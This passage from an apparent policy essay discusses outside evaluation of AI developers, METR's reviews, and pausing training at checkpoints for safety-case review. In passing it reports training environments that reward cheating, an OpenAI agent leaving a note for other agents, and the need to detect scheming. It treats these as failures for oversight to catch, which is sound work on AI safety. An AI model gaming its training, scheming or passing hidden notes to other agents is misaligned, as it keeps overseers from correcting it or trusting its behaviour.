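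In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this kind of scrutiny. After METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). However, relying on one small organisation has a drawback, because METR may overlook the same type of failure at all four companies. The companies would be safer with evaluators who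 use different methods.

### Safety cases before training continues

Some faults arise during training, before there is a finished model to audit. Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, requiring positive evidence of safety before each stage, and giving someone outside the release team the power to stop the process. A company could apply the same rule to training by pausing at set points and continuing only if its safety case still held.

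Such a pause could reveal training tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic's review flagged more than 10% of its training environments. At that rate, a random sample of 30 would have had at least a 96% chance of including a flagged one. A reviewer would still have to recognise the problem, which some of Anthropic's reviewers did not. A check of the agents' messages might also have found the note that one of OpenAI's agents left for others in May.

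The reviewers must be able to choose their own samples, see the original records, and delay the next stage. Apollo Research argues that outsiders can examine sensitive details of a training run and publish only their conclusion, which protects the company's secrets. It adds that developers know their own runs better than any outsider could, but that detecting scheming takes separate expertise, which outside specialists can use at several companies.

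Time is the main practical difficulty. One round of review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and no company will repeat that at every pause. A company could instead have outsiders review the full safety case before training starts, then check only a few indicators and any changes at each pause. If an indicator crossed its threshold, training would stop until someone explained why.

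The safety case also needs an expiry point. DeepMind argued that Gemini was safe because it lacked certain abilities, while its developers were working to improve some of them. A company that makes this kind of argument should decide before training begins which test result would invalidate the argument.
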